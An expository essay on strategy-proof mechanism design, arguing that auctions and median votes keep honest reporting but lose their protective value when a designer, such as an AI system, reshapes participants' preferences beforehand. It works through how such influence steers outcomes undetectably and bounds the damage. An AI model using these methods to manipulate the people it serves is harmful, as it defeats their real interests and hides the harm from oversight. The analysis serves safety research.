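# Strategy-proof rules when an AI system can change what people want

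## What strategy-proofness promises and what it takes as given

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who want different things and who know their own wants better than anyone else does. Such rules include auctions, voting systems, schemes for placing pupils in schools and formulas for splitting a budget between departments. Whoever runs the rule has to ask people what they want, and people often have a reason to answer dishonestly. A rule is *strategy-proof* when nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Work on strategy-proof rules goes back to the early 1960s, and economists now know a good deal about which ones can exist.

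Strategy-proofness covers what people report about their preferences, not how those preferences formed. That omission was tolerable when an auctioneer or a town clerk ran the rule, since neither could do much to change what bidders or voters wanted. It matters more with AI systems. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026), a survey of sixty years of work, dates the arrival of learning AI systems as designers of mechanisms to 2023, and people may consult the same system that runs a rule every day. If that system can change what they want, it is no longer obvious how much a guarantee about honest reporting benefits them.

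### The inequality

The *designer* is whoever sets and runs the rule: a government, a firm, an auction house, an AI system. Each person i has a *type*, θᵢ, meaning their private information, which here is mainly their preferences over the possible outcomes. Each person sends the designer a *report*, which has the same form as a type but need not match the true one. The *outcome rule*, f, is the function that turns everyone's reports into an outcome. Write θ₋ᵢ for the reports of everybody except i, and uᵢ(x, θᵢ) for how good outcome x is for person i when their type is θᵢ. Then f is strategy-proof if

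uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(f(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ)

for every person i, every type θᵢ, every misreport θ′ᵢ and every combination of reports θ₋ᵢ that the others might send. The literature also calls this property dominant-strategy incentive compatibility.

The definition is strong mostly because it covers "every combination of reports". Honesty has to be at least as good as lying whether the others are honest, lie, or answer at random, so nobody needs to guess what anyone else will do. The definition is weak in other respects. It permits ties, so a rule that ignores all reports and always picks the same outcome is strategy-proof. It also covers only one person's misreport at a time, so a group of bidders who collude may still gain.

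The symbol θᵢ appears twice on the left-hand side, inside f as person i's honest report and outside f as the preferences by which person i judges the outcome. On the right-hand side, the report changes to θ′ᵢ, but person i still judges the outcome by θᵢ. Strategy-proofness therefore compares the outcomes of two reports using the preferences person i had when reporting.

### An auction and a budget vote

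Two people, A and B, want the same item, which A values at 10 and B values at 8. In a *second-price auction*, each submits a sealed bid, the higher bidder wins, and the winner pays the other's bid. If both bid their true values, A wins, pays 8 and gains 2, while B gets nothing and pays nothing.

A cannot do better than by bidding 10. A bid of 9 or 50 still wins at a price of 8, and a bid of 7 loses the item and forgoes the gain of 2. B could win only by bidding above 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 8 to them. *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, a set of lecture notes from Brown University, gives the general argument in two cases. Let v be a bidder's value and p the highest bid among the others. If v is at least p, every bid above p yields v − p, which is zero or more, and every bid below p yields zero. If v is at most p, every bid above p yields v − p, which is now zero or less,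 and every bid below p yields zero. Bidding exactly v gives the better result in both cases, and the bidder does not need to know p to do it.

The price rule makes the auction strategy-proof. If the winner paid their own bid instead, A would want to bid just over 8 when B bid 8 and just over 5 when B bid 5, so A's best bid would depend on a guess about B's bid.

The second example involves no payments. Five people vote on the size of a budget, and their ideal figures are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The designer collects the figures and picks the median, 30. Assume that each person has *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that they like the budget less the further it moves from their ideal in either direction.

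The person whose ideal is 40 cannot gain by misreporting. Any report of 30 or more leaves the median at 30. A report of 25 moves it to 25, and a report of 5 moves it to 20, both of which are worse for someone who wanted 40. The person at 10 can only move the median up, further from their ideal, and the person at 30 already has what they want. The same holds for any five reports. If the middle two of the other four reports are a and b, with a the lower, one voter's report can produce any outcome from a to b and no others. An honest report gives the voter their ideal if it lies between a and b, and otherwise whichever of the two is nearer. With single-peaked preferences, that is the best outcome the voter can get.

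Averaging would not have this property. The mean of the five figures is also 30, but the person who wants 50 could report 100 and raise the mean to 40, which they would prefer.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, gave the median its special standing. He studied schemes in which each voter names only a favourite point on a line. He showed that if such a scheme is strategy-proof, efficient and indifferent to who cast which vote, it elects the median of the voters' ballots and a set of fixed ballots chosen by the designer. There is one fewer fixed ballot than there are voters, so five voters require four. If two of these are at the bottom of the scale and two at the top, they cancel out, and the scheme elects the median of the voters' own ballots.

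In both the auction and the vote, the other people's reports fix a menu for person i, and i's own report only selects from it. In the auction, A can either buy the item for 8 or get nothing and pay nothing. The menu for the voter at 40 is every budget from 20 to 30. Novikov gives the general result, which economists call the taxation principle: a rule is strategy-proof exactly when each person faces a menu that their own report cannot alter and receives the best option on it for them. "Best" means best according to the reported type, so a person who reports honestly gets the option they most prefer.

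### How far such rules reach

The median rule's strategy-proofness depends on voters having single-peaked preferences. Suppose the voter at 10 thinks that spending 10 keeps the old park tidy, 40 builds a new one, and 30 wastes money on half a park. If this voter honestly reports 10, the median is 30, the outcome they like least of the three. They do better by falsely reporting 40, which makes the median 40.

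That failure is an instance of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If there are at least three possible outcomes, people may rank them in any order, and every outcome can come about under some set of reports, then the only strategy-proof rules that leave nothing to chance are dictatorships, in which one person's favourite always wins. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the theorem from a broader result about games in which players may send any kind of message. Useful strategy-proof rules therefore exist only where the designer can count on people's preferences having a certain form, such as a single peak, or a value in money minus the price.

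The *revelation principle* extends the definition's reach further. If each person in a procedure has a best way to behave whatever the others do, the designer could instead ask people for their types and carry out that behaviour for them. The outcome would be the same, and an honest report would be a best report. So the inequality also bears on procedures that use clicks or ratings to settle an outcome, provided people have such a best way to behave.

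### Every belief, but not every preference

Much of mechanism design uses weaker standards than strategy-proofness. A common one, Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires only that honesty be each person's best strategy on average, given a probability distribution over the other people's types. The designer and all the participants must then agree on that distribution, and the rule may fail if they have it wrong. *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris 2012) recounts an objection the economist Robert Wilson made in the 1980s. He thought game theorists were too ready to treat one player's probability estimates about another as something everybody knows, and wrote, "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality."

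In a well-known family of models, a seller can design an auction that takes the bidders' entire gain from trade. Bergemann and Morris credit Zvika Neeman with showing in 2004 why this result is fragile. It requires a one-to-one link between what a bidder wants and what that bidder believes about the rivals, so that the seller can infer the wants from the beliefs.

Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris turned Wilson's complaint into a research programme, *robust mechanism design*. They split a person's private information into a *payoff type*, which fixes what the person gets out of each outcome, and the person's beliefs about everyone else, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. They then looked for rules that work for all beliefs. Where each person's payoff depends only on their own type, as it does in the auction and the budget vote, this search leads back to the inequality above.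 Their *Robust mechanism design* (2005) shows that in such settings a rule that makes honesty best against every possible set of honest opponents is also strategy-proof, and vice versa. If B's true value has no effect on what the item is worth to A, then B matters to A only through B's bid, and a bid of 8 is the same to A whether it is honest or not. Any bid B might make would be honest for some possible B, so a rule that makes honesty best for A against every honest B also makes it best against a dishonest one.

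Designing a mechanism is harder when one person's value depends on what others know, as with an oil field that each bidder has surveyed separately. In *Robust virtual implementation*, Bergemann and Morris (2009) analyze a case with I bidders in which bidder i's value for the item is their own type plus γ times the sum of everyone else's types. If the absolute value of γ is less than 1/(I − 1), which is one half for three bidders, a designer can build a mechanism in which bidders with different types are certain to act differently, whatever they believe about one another. Otherwise, no mechanism can guarantee this.

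So robustness in this literature means robustness to beliefs. The 2009 paper aims for a single mechanism that succeeds on every structure of beliefs compatible with "fixed payoff types and utility functions". Even in the oil-field case, where A's value varies with what B and C know, it varies by a formula set in the model from the start. The designer knows the list of possible payoff types but not which one each person has, and cannot change the list or anyone's type.

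### Why AI safety researchers look to such rules

Anyone who builds an AI system that acts on human preferences faces the problem mechanism design was invented to solve, which is that people may misreport what they want. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. Raters disagree, so developers have to combine their ratings, and *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on machine learning, warns that raters who expect to benefit from a certain pattern of answers may rate strategically. It teaches the median rule and the second-price auction as remedies.

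Strategy-proofness is attractive for safety because its guarantee does not depend on a forecast of human behaviour. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews work, much of it at Google DeepMind, in which neural networks learn to set auction rules, taxes and redistribution schemes. It notes that real decisions are noisy and often depart from what models of rational agents predict, and that more powerful learning systems tend to be harder to interpret. A strategy-proof rule avoids some of these problems because an honest report remains the best one whatever the other participants do, and for whatever reason. The menu result also allows designers to build the property into a network. If a bidder's report cannot affect their own menu, and they always receive the best item on it by their reported values, the rule is strategy-proof whatever training does to the rest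 of the network.

The guarantee concerns what is in a person's interest, so a bidder who misunderstands the auction may still bid badly. Tacchetti and colleagues write that the second-price auction's promise of honesty holds "under strong assumptions". Bidders must understand the rule, care only about their value minus the price, and not collude. They must also have values for the auction to reveal.

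### The fixed-type assumption

That last requirement is easy to pass over because the notation already contains it. To write θᵢ at all is to assume the following:

- Types exist before the designer applies the rule.
- The designer cannot move them.
- The type that reports is the type that judges the result.

Together these make up the *fixed-type assumption*. Each clause can fail without the others, as in school placement, where strategy-proof rules are in use. Suppose an office asks parents to rank five schools. Some parents have never thought about three of the five and make up a ranking on the spot, so they had no prior type for the report to match. Other parents arrive with a firm ranking, but the office also writes the school descriptions, and a favorable description of an undersubscribed school changes their ranking before they submit it. A third family ranks the schools carefully in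 January but by September has come to care about different things, through nobody's doing. The office can run a strategy-proof rule in all three cases, and the inequality will hold for the preferences on the form.

The school descriptions are a case of *influence*, meaning any act of the designer that changes people's types, as distinct from the outcome rule that maps reports to results. Influence does not appear in the inequality, where the designer chooses f and takes θᵢ as given. This reflects how the field divides its work more than any finding that preferences are fixed, and not every tradition divides it the same way. Novikov contrasts mechanism design, which sets the rules for given participants with given information, with the theory of control in organisations, which grew out of Soviet control theory. The latter counts participants' goal functions and what they know about one another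 among the things a principal may control. In the incentive problems he surveys, however, the principal changes goal functions by attaching rewards to actions, not by altering what anyone values.

Some work in mechanism design relaxes the assumption. Dynamic models, for rules that run over many rounds, let types change between rounds according to a law of motion specified in the model. The one-shot theory behind the auction and the median vote does not allow for such changes, and both examples look different once the designer can influence the 8 or the 30 before asking for it.

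## What survives when the designer changes preferences first

Suppose the auctioneer spends the week before the auction using advertisements and friendly conversation to raise B's valuation of the item from 8 to 9.9. The auction rule stays the same. A and B both bid honestly, and neither could do better with any other bid.

To see why, write θ for the types people start with, c for whatever the designer does to change them, and θᶜ for the types they hold when they report. The definition of strategy-proofness covers every type a person might have. Person i's new type, θᵢᶜ, is one of those, so the inequality holds for it:

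uᵢ(f(θᵢᶜ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢᶜ) ≥ uᵢ(f(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢᶜ)

for every misreport θ′ᵢ and every combination of reports θ₋ᵢ from the others. That is the whole proof. It makes no difference whether person i came to hold θᵢᶜ through good advice, flattery or fraud. Nor does i need to find out whether the designer has worked on anyone else, because the inequality already covers whatever the others now report.

The argument holds only if the new preferences are of the kind the rule was designed for. The median rule, for instance, is no longer guaranteed to be strategy-proof if influence leaves voters with preferences that are not single-peaked.

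The influence must also end before anyone reports. Suppose instead that the auctioneer reads A's bid and then persuades B to value the item at just below that bid. If A truthfully bids 10, B's value rises to 9.9 and A pays 9.9. If A bids 8.5, B's value goes to 8.4 and A gets the item for 8.4. A now gains by lying because A's bid changes the price A pays.

### The auction after influence

Here are four versions of the auction, with honest bids in each.

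| Values at the time of bidding | Winner | Price | Winner's gain by the value held when bidding | Winner's gain by the initial value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10, B 8 (no influence) | A | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| A 10, B raised to 9.9 | A | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A 10, B raised to 12 | B | 10 | 2 | −2 |
| A lowered to 5, B 8 | B | 5 | 3 | 3 |

When B's value rises to 9.9, A still wins but gains only 0.1 instead of 2, even though the designer never changed A's preferences. The price on A's menu has risen from 8 to 9.9. Strategy-proofness ensures that A's own bid cannot change that menu, but the designer can still change it through B. A crooked auctioneer could get the same price by planting a false bid of 9.9, and an investigator might catch that, but here there is no false bid to find because B really would pay 9.9.

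When B's value rises from 8 to 12, B wins and pays A's value, 10. B gains 2 by the new value but loses 2 by the value B held a week earlier, and the item goes to the person who wanted it less at the start. The seller does not need to know A's value, because the price is always the lower of the two values and raising B's too far does not reduce it. The seller collects 10 whether B's value ends up at 12 or at 1,000, and can get more only by raising A's value too.

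In the last row, the auctioneer wants B to get the item cheaply rather than to raise revenue, and achieves this by persuading A to value the item at 5. A then bids 5 and loses. Given this new value, A has no reason to object, but with the initial value of 10, A would have won and gained 2.

### What full control would allow

Now suppose the designer can give people any types, and that every outcome results from some *profile* of types, meaning one type for each person. Then for any outcome x, there is a profile θ* with f(θ*) = x. The designer changes everyone's types from θ to θ*. Because the rule is strategy-proof, people do best by reporting their new types truthfully, so the rule returns x. The designer can therefore obtain any outcome while following the announced rule, and nobody misreports.

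A designer who can overwrite the agents' types does not need to know θ, because it already knows that honest agents will report the types it gave them.

A designer can often get the outcome it wants with much less than full control over people's preferences. In the budget vote, where the ideal figures were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, a designer who wants a budget of 50 has to change two people's minds. If the people at 30 and 40 come to want 50, the figures become 10, 20, 50, 50 and 50, and the median is 50. A designer content with 40 has to change only the person at 30. Under a dictatorship, the designer has to change only the dictator's mind.

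The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also assumes that every outcome results from some profile, and most people would want a voting rule to meet this condition. A rule that always sets the budget at 30 is immune to influence, but only because it ignores the voters. The more outcomes people can bring about through their reports, the more the designer can bring about by changing what they want. A designer who decreed a budget of 50 would be openly overriding the voters. If the designer instead changes two voters' preferences, an honest vote produces the same budget, with three of the five voters asking for exactly 50.

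Nobody fully controls what other people want, and a designer with less influence can obtain less. But that constraint comes from the limits on the designer's influence, not from strategy-proofness.

### What people wanted strategy-proofness for

Azevedo and Budish (2011) give the usual case for strategy-proof rules: the designer need not know what participants want or believe, participants need not form beliefs about one another, and this simplicity makes the rules somewhat fairer. Most people would add that the outcome ought to depend on what participants really want. Influencing participants' preferences affects each of these benefits very differently.

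Participants still have no need to strategise when they report. A can bid 10 without wondering about B or what the auctioneer has been telling B. But the rule does not remove reasons to strategise beforehand. If B, whose value is 8, foresees a campaign that would raise it to 12, B would like to avoid the auctioneer for a week, or instruct an agent today to bid 8 and ignore any later calls. Either precaution is worth 2 to B, judged by B's present value. If the campaign would raise B's value only to 9.9, A would pay up to 1.9 to keep the auctioneer away from B.

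When the designer can shape what participants want, simple rules no longer spare them from having to trust the designer. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) points out that people make mistakes even where honesty is their best strategy. For example, some applicants to degree programmes in Israel and Hungary ranked a programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one. The paper argues that participants have to see for themselves that honesty is safe, and that a simple enough mechanism lets them do this without trusting the designer. This is right about how the designer runs the rule, but simplifying the rule doesn't protect participants from influence on their preferences, which happens outside it.

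Outcomes still follow people's preferences, but only the preferences they hold when they report them. If five people vote honestly and the rule picks the median, the result reflects what they want at that moment, which may be far from what they wanted a month earlier. Honest reports are also useful as data, because a school authority can use parents' honest rankings to decide which schools to enlarge. But if the authority promotes a school and then enlarges it because parents now rank it first, it is treating the effect of its own advertising as evidence of demand.

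Protecting unsophisticated people has been a deciding reason for real policy. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) describes how Boston used to assign pupils. The city filled each school with pupils who had ranked it first, and only then looked at second choices. A family that put a popular school second wasted the choice, since the school would already be full. One parents' group advised its members to avoid this, and even the city's own guide suggested considering less popular schools as a first choice. Many families did not follow such advice. Of 15,135 pupils in the main analysis, 2,910 listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two, and 782 of these got no place. Of those 782, 63 would have got a school on their list if they had left the second one off.

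Sixty-three is a small number, but it counts only one kind of mistake, which researchers can spot without knowing what a family really wants. In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted to switch to a strategy-proof procedure, and a critical argument for the change was fairness to families who did not know how to choose strategically under the old one.

That protection still holds between families. A family that ranks schools honestly cannot lose out to a neighbour who knows more about which ones fill up. But it has no such protection against the authority, because officials who want to fill an unpopular school can send out an attractive brochure. This is a guess, but the parents it sways most may well be those with the least time to visit schools, who would often be the same parents the reform set out to help. The harm would also be much harder to find. The economists could identify their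 63 pupils because putting two oversubscribed schools at the top was a mistake *whatever* the family preferred. A family that has come to prefer the school in the brochure, and ranks it first, has made no such mistake, and its form looks just like that of a family that had wanted the school all along.

### Information and taste

The auctioneer might reply that sellers have always tried to persuade buyers, and that B may have learned that the item is better than B thought. Influence includes this case, since B bids according to what B expects the item to be worth. But persuasion by information has a limit that a change of taste does not.

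*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to reach the correct verdict. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3, and the judge convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run but must report its findings truthfully. His best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so in three cases out of seven when the defendant is innocent. Evidence of guilt then turns up 60% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6) and raises the judge's probability of guilt to exactly 0.5. The other 40% of the time, she becomes certain that the defendant is innocent.

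The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. This is the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve. A rational person's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to the belief held before, as they do here: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition *Bayes plausibility* and prove that it is the only restriction rationality imposes. If the evidence makes the judge more confident of guilt in some cases, it must make her less confident in others. The investigation doesn't make her less accurate, since she is right 70% of the time with it and would be right just as often if she acquitted everybody.

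Suppose the prosecutor can change what the judge cares about. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule this out by assuming that the persuader cannot affect the other person's payoffs. At first the judge cares equally about acquitting the innocent and convicting the guilty. Suppose she comes to care only 3/7 as much about a just acquittal as about a just conviction. When the probability of guilt is 0.3, convicting is worth 0.3 to her and acquitting is worth 0.7 × 3/7, which is also 0.3. If she convicts when indifferent, as she does in the original example, she now convicts every defendant without seeing any evidence, and she is right 30% of the time. Her new preferences don't have to average out to her old ones.

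The same contrast appears in the auction, where a seller who can change B's taste gets 9.9 every time, while one who can only inform B averages at most 8. Keep A's value at 10, and suppose the item is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12 to B, who doesn't know which and so expects 8. B's best bid is this expected value whatever the rivals bid, as *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion* (2026) explains. If the seller tells B nothing, B bids 8 and the price is 8. If the seller tells B the truth, B bids 4 or 12, and the price is 4 or 10, which averages 7. No other disclosure gets the average above 8, because the price can never exceed B's expected value, which has to average 8 across everything B might learn. A general result in the paper, for its own auction model, is that a seller facing two bidders does best by telling them nothing more than they already know.

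Disclosure can raise the seller's revenue when there are more bidders, but the bidders may then investigate for themselves. Tian (2026), in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions Revisited*, starts from an earlier result that, when bidders do not know their own values, the seller earns most by revealing low values exactly and lumping the high ones together. Tian then lets bidders pay to investigate, as a collector might commission an appraisal of a painting, and shows that this policy is no longer the best in general, even in simple cases, because the bidders whom the seller leaves uninformed have a reason to investigate. A bidder whose taste has changed has no comparable remedy, since an appraiser can tell B whether the painting is authentic but not whether B ought to have grown so fond of it.

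This contrast is clearest for people who update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, and real people often do not. For example, someone might move only part of the way that the evidence warrants. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) considers a persuader whose payoff rises in proportion to the listener's belief. Such a persuader gains nothing on average from a Bayesian listener, whose beliefs average out to where they started, but can gain by releasing information in stages to listeners who update in certain other ways. So the limit on information is weaker in practice than the judge's case suggests. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly remark that if persuasion systematically harms the people it is aimed at, limited rationality may be the reason.

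### A seller who raises everyone's values

Haoyang Wu has written two preprints about a seller who changes bidders' values directly, with no averaging condition. Both are single-author papers that contain errors, so they serve better as illustrations than as authorities. In *Profitable Bayesian implementation in one-shot mechanism settings*, Wu (2018) describes an auctioneer who rents a luxurious hotel for the sale. The bidders take the luxury as a sign that the item is precious, and their values rise. Wu acknowledges that the item may be poor and the hotel a deception.

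Wu (2023), in *Constructing a type-adjustable mechanism to obtain Pareto-optimal outcomes*, sets out the model more fully. Two bidders have independent initial values, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller spends c to multiply each bidder's value by 1 + β√c, where β measures how easily values move. The bidders then enter a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays their own bid, and in equilibrium each bids half their raised value. That auction is not strategy-proof, but a second-price auction is, and it would produce the same average results.

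On average the seller earns (1 + β√c)/3 − c, which is greatest when c = β²/36. That spending multiplies every value by 1 + β²/6. The seller then earns 1/3 + β²/36, compared with 1/3 without influence. According to Wu, each bidder's average gain also rises, from 1/6 to 1/6 + β²/36, so everyone appears to be better off.

Wu measures the bidders' gains by their raised values, as his definitions explicitly state. Measured by the initial values, each bidder's average gain is 1/6 − β²/36. Influence lowers this average by β²/36 and increases the average measured by the raised values by the same amount. Once β² exceeds 6, the winner pays more on average than the item was worth to them before the seller influenced them. With β = 3, for example, the seller spends 0.25 and earns 0.58, and each bidder gains 0.42 on average by the raised values and loses 0.08 by the initial ones.

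Wu also compares his auction with the best standard one, in which the seller refuses bids below 1/2 and earns 5/12 on average. He puts each bidder's average gain in that auction at 13/24. This is impossible, because two such gains add up to more than 1 and the higher of the two values averages only 2/3. The correct figure is 1/12. The error weakens Wu's own case. Measured by the raised values, the seller and the bidders all do better than in the standard auction once β² exceeds 3, not 13.5 as he states. Measured by the initial values, they never all do better, because the bidders' gains fall below 1/12 at the same point, β² = 3, where the seller's earnings pass 5/12.

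Whether the revelation principle holds also depends on which types one uses. In 2018, Wu concluded that it fails once the seller has adjusted the bidders' types. In 2023, he restated it for the adjusted types, θᶜ, and called the proof straightforward. It is straightforward because the standard argument applies unchanged once θᶜ is treated as the bidders' types, which is also why honest reporting survives influence in general.

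Whether the raised or the initial values better measure how the bidders fared depends partly on how the seller spent money to raise them. Wu's examples include both the hotel, which may deceive bidders, and a training course that helps them understand the item. A bidder who has taken a good course could reasonably prefer to have the outcome judged by the new value, while one misled by the hotel would probably prefer the old value.

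## How much preference change a rule can withstand

Wu's auctioneer could multiply bidders' values by a modest factor but could not set them freely, and few real influencers could. A designer with full control over people's types can get any outcome from a strategy-proof rule. One with less control may get very little, depending on the rule. Under some strategy-proof rules, the outcome can change when one person's preferences change, while under others it stays the same until most people's preferences have changed.

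### How many people the designer has to convert

Suppose the designer can make a chosen person want any figure. In the budget vote, with ideals of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, one conversion was enough for a budget of 40 and two for a budget of 50, which is the highest median two conversions can produce. A budget of 100, twice the highest original ideal, takes three conversions, because the median is the third-highest figure and so three people must want at least 100.

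The table counts conversions for four rules, all of which pick 30 at the start.

| Rule | To reach 40 | To reach 50 | To reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the five ideals | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Median with four fixed ballots at 30 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Dictatorship of the person at 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average (not strategy-proof) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row uses the fixed ballots that Moulin's theorem allows. The designer adds four ballots of 30 to the five real ones and takes the median of all nine, so the budget moves from 30 only if all five people want it higher or all five want it lower. This makes the budget hard to shift by influencing voters, but it also makes the rule less responsive to what voters want. If four people want 50 and one wants 10, the budget stays at 30.

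If the four fixed ballots are at the bottom of the scale instead, the rule picks the lowest of the five ideals. Raising the budget to 100 then takes five conversions, but cutting it to zero takes only one. If a rule picks the kth-lowest of n ideals, pushing the outcome up without limit takes n − k + 1 conversions, and pushing it down without limit takes k. The two numbers add up to n + 1, and they are equal under the plain median.

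In statistics, the *breakdown point* is the share of the data that someone must alter before the result can go arbitrarily far. *MAC Advice for Facility Location Mechanism Design* (Barak, Gupta and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) gives it as 1/n for the mean of n points and 1/2 for the median.

A strategy-proof rule can have a low breakdown point even if it is not a dictatorship. Suppose a town along one road has to place two libraries, and people care only about the distance to the nearer one. The town puts one library at the lowest location anyone reports and the other at the highest. This is strategy-proof, since the people at the two ends get a library exactly where they want it, and anyone in between could only push a library further away. Now let half the town want a library at 0 and half at 1. Barak and colleagues use this case to show that a different rule, which minimises total distance, is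 fragile. If one person comes to want a library at a spot far beyond 1, either rule puts a library there. Under the rule that uses the two ends, everybody at 1 then has to travel to 0.

Even for the median, how far the budget can move depends on how closely the original ideals agree, as well as on the number of converts. On a line, as long as the converts are fewer than half, each one can move the median at most one place along the original list of ideals. Two converts can therefore take the budget from 30 to 50. If the five ideals had been 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32, two converts could have taken it no further than 32. Barak and colleagues prove something similar for points in any space with distances. When a small share of the points moves anywhere, the point with the least total distance to the others shifts by at most a small multiple of the average distance from it.

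A designer might also recruit new voters instead of converting the old ones. *Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2026) contains a lemma that limits the effect. If there are c times as many newcomers as original voters, with c below 1, the median moves by at most 2/(1 − c) times the original voters' average distance from it. In the budget vote the average distance is 12, so two newcomers can move the median by at most 40. The true maximum is 10, so the bound is loose here, but it holds even when positions don't lie on a line, and it can be calculated without knowing any individual voter's position.

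### Small changes in everyone's preferences

An AI system that talks to everyone is perhaps more likely to change many people's preferences slightly than a few people's completely. Let d be the largest change it causes in any one person's preferences. Finding d for a particular system takes experiments, but the rule determines how much damage changes of up to d can do.

In the median vote, if nobody's ideal moves by more than d, the budget moves by at most d. Three of the five people start with ideals of 30 or less. After the influence, those three want at most 30 + d, so the median is at most 30 + d. Three people also start with ideals of 30 or more, so the median is at least 30 − d. The budget moves by the full d if everyone's ideal shifts by d in the same direction.

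The effects of converting a few people and nudging the rest add up. Barak and colleagues model a designer who has predictions of where people are, a minority of which may be completely wrong while the rest are off by at most a small amount. The model also fits an influencer who converts a few people and nudges the others. If the influencer converts one person and moves everyone else by at most 5, the budget can reach 45 at most.

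In the second-price auction, suppose each bidder's value moves by at most d. The item may go to a different bidder, but measured by the original values, the new winner values it at most 2d less than the person who should have had it. Write v for original values and v′ for influenced ones, and let h be the bidder with the highest original value and w the new winner. Then

v(w) ≥ v′(w) − d ≥ v′(h) − d ≥ v(h) − 2d.

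The middle step holds because w won, so w's influenced value is at least as high as h's. Influence therefore cannot change the winner when the lead is more than 2d. For example, if A values the item at 10 and B at 8, influence that moves each value by less than 1 cannot change the winner. It can still change the price, which may rise by up to d.

The same figure appears in *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2014), which considers bidders who know only that an item's value to them lies in some range of width δ. The paper proves that the second-price auction can then lose as much as 2δ, but no more. Suppose one bidder's value is either 90 or 100, and the other's is either 100 or 110. Both bid 100, the tie goes to the first, and the true values turn out to be 90 and 110. The loss is the difference between them, 20, which is twice the width of the ranges. The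 arithmetic is the same whether the gap between bid and value comes from ignorance or from somebody's campaign.

The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* rule, or VCG, extends the second-price auction to any choice among outcomes. Each person reports what every outcome is worth to them in money, and the designer picks the outcome with the highest total. Each person then pays the amount by which their taking part lowers the total for everyone else. Suppose there are n people, and influence moves each person's value for each outcome by at most d. Let x be the outcome the rule now picks and y the one with the highest original total. Summing over everybody,

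Σv(x) ≥ Σv′(x) − nd ≥ Σv′(y) − nd ≥ Σv(y) − 2nd.

So the loss is at most 2dn, or 2d per head, and it can come very close to that. Suppose 100 residents each value a park at 51 and a road at 49, and a campaign lowers each resident's value for the park by 1.01 and raises their value for the road by 1.01. The road now wins by 5,001 to 4,999. Measured by the original values, the town loses 200, and the bound is 202.

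The auction has a much better bound than the town because only one bidder's value counts for each outcome. If the rule sells m items, at most m people get anything, and the bound becomes 2d times the smaller of n and m. In *Knightian Robustness from Regret Minimization*, also from 2014, Chiesa, Micali and Zhu prove the equivalent bound for bidders who are unsure of their values and bid to keep their worst possible regret low. Their proof is longer because such bidders may bid outside the range of values they think possible.

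Strategy-proofness plays a small part in these proofs. It ensures that people report v′ honestly, and the rest comes from choosing the highest total. But strategy-proofness does provide one bound by itself. Suppose the designer influences only person i, and no outcome's worth to i changes by more than d. Let x be the outcome i would have got without influence and xᶜ the outcome i gets with it. Then

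uᵢ(xᶜ, θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(xᶜ, θᵢᶜ) − d ≥ uᵢ(x, θᵢᶜ) − d ≥ uᵢ(x, θᵢ) − 2d.

The middle step holds by strategy-proofness, since i, whose type is now θᵢᶜ, does at least as well by reporting θᵢᶜ as by reporting θᵢ. So under any strategy-proof rule, you lose little from a small change in your own preferences, even judged by the preferences you started with.

A small change in one person's preferences can cause large losses for others. Suppose a dictator values a budget of 30 at 5.0 and a budget of 50 at 4.9. Lowering the first value by 0.06 and raising the second by 0.06 makes 50 the favourite. The dictator loses 0.1 by the original values, which is within the bound, but nothing limits what the other four people lose.

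The first of the two papers by Chiesa and colleagues has a discouraging result for anyone seeking a rule under which an honest report is best by both a bidder's old value and the new one. Suppose each bidder reports a range of values, and reporting the right range must be best whichever value in it is the true one. Then reporting either of two ranges that both contain 5 and 6 must give the same chance of winning and the same average price. To see why, suppose reporting the first range wins with probability p at an average price t, and reporting the second wins with probability q at an average price s. A bidder with the first range and a value of 6 must prefer the first report, so 6p − t ≥ 6q − s. A bidder with the second range and a value of 5 must prefer the second, so 5q − s ≥ 5p − t. Adding the two inequalities gives p ≥ q, and swapping the 5 and the 6 gives q ≥ p. So p = q, and the inequalities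 then give t = s.

If a chain of such overlaps connects all the possible ranges, a bidder's report has no effect on that bidder's chance of winning. If n bidders all report a low range, at least one of them has a chance of 1/n or less, and that bidder's chance would be no higher if they valued the item at a million. A plain second-price auction does far better, since its loss is at most 2δ.

### What it costs to change votes

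Computer scientists have studied since 2006 how much it takes to change the result of an election, a problem they call *bribery*. In *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006) define it as deciding whether an outsider, given every voter's ranking of the candidates, can make a favoured candidate win by changing the rankings of at most k voters. In a second version, each voter has a price and the outsider has a budget. The three researchers add that the word implies no moral failing by the voters and that bribes are "simply payments". *Coalition Tactics* (2026) extends the definition to parliamentary elections, with a cost for each change to each voter's ranking of the parties.

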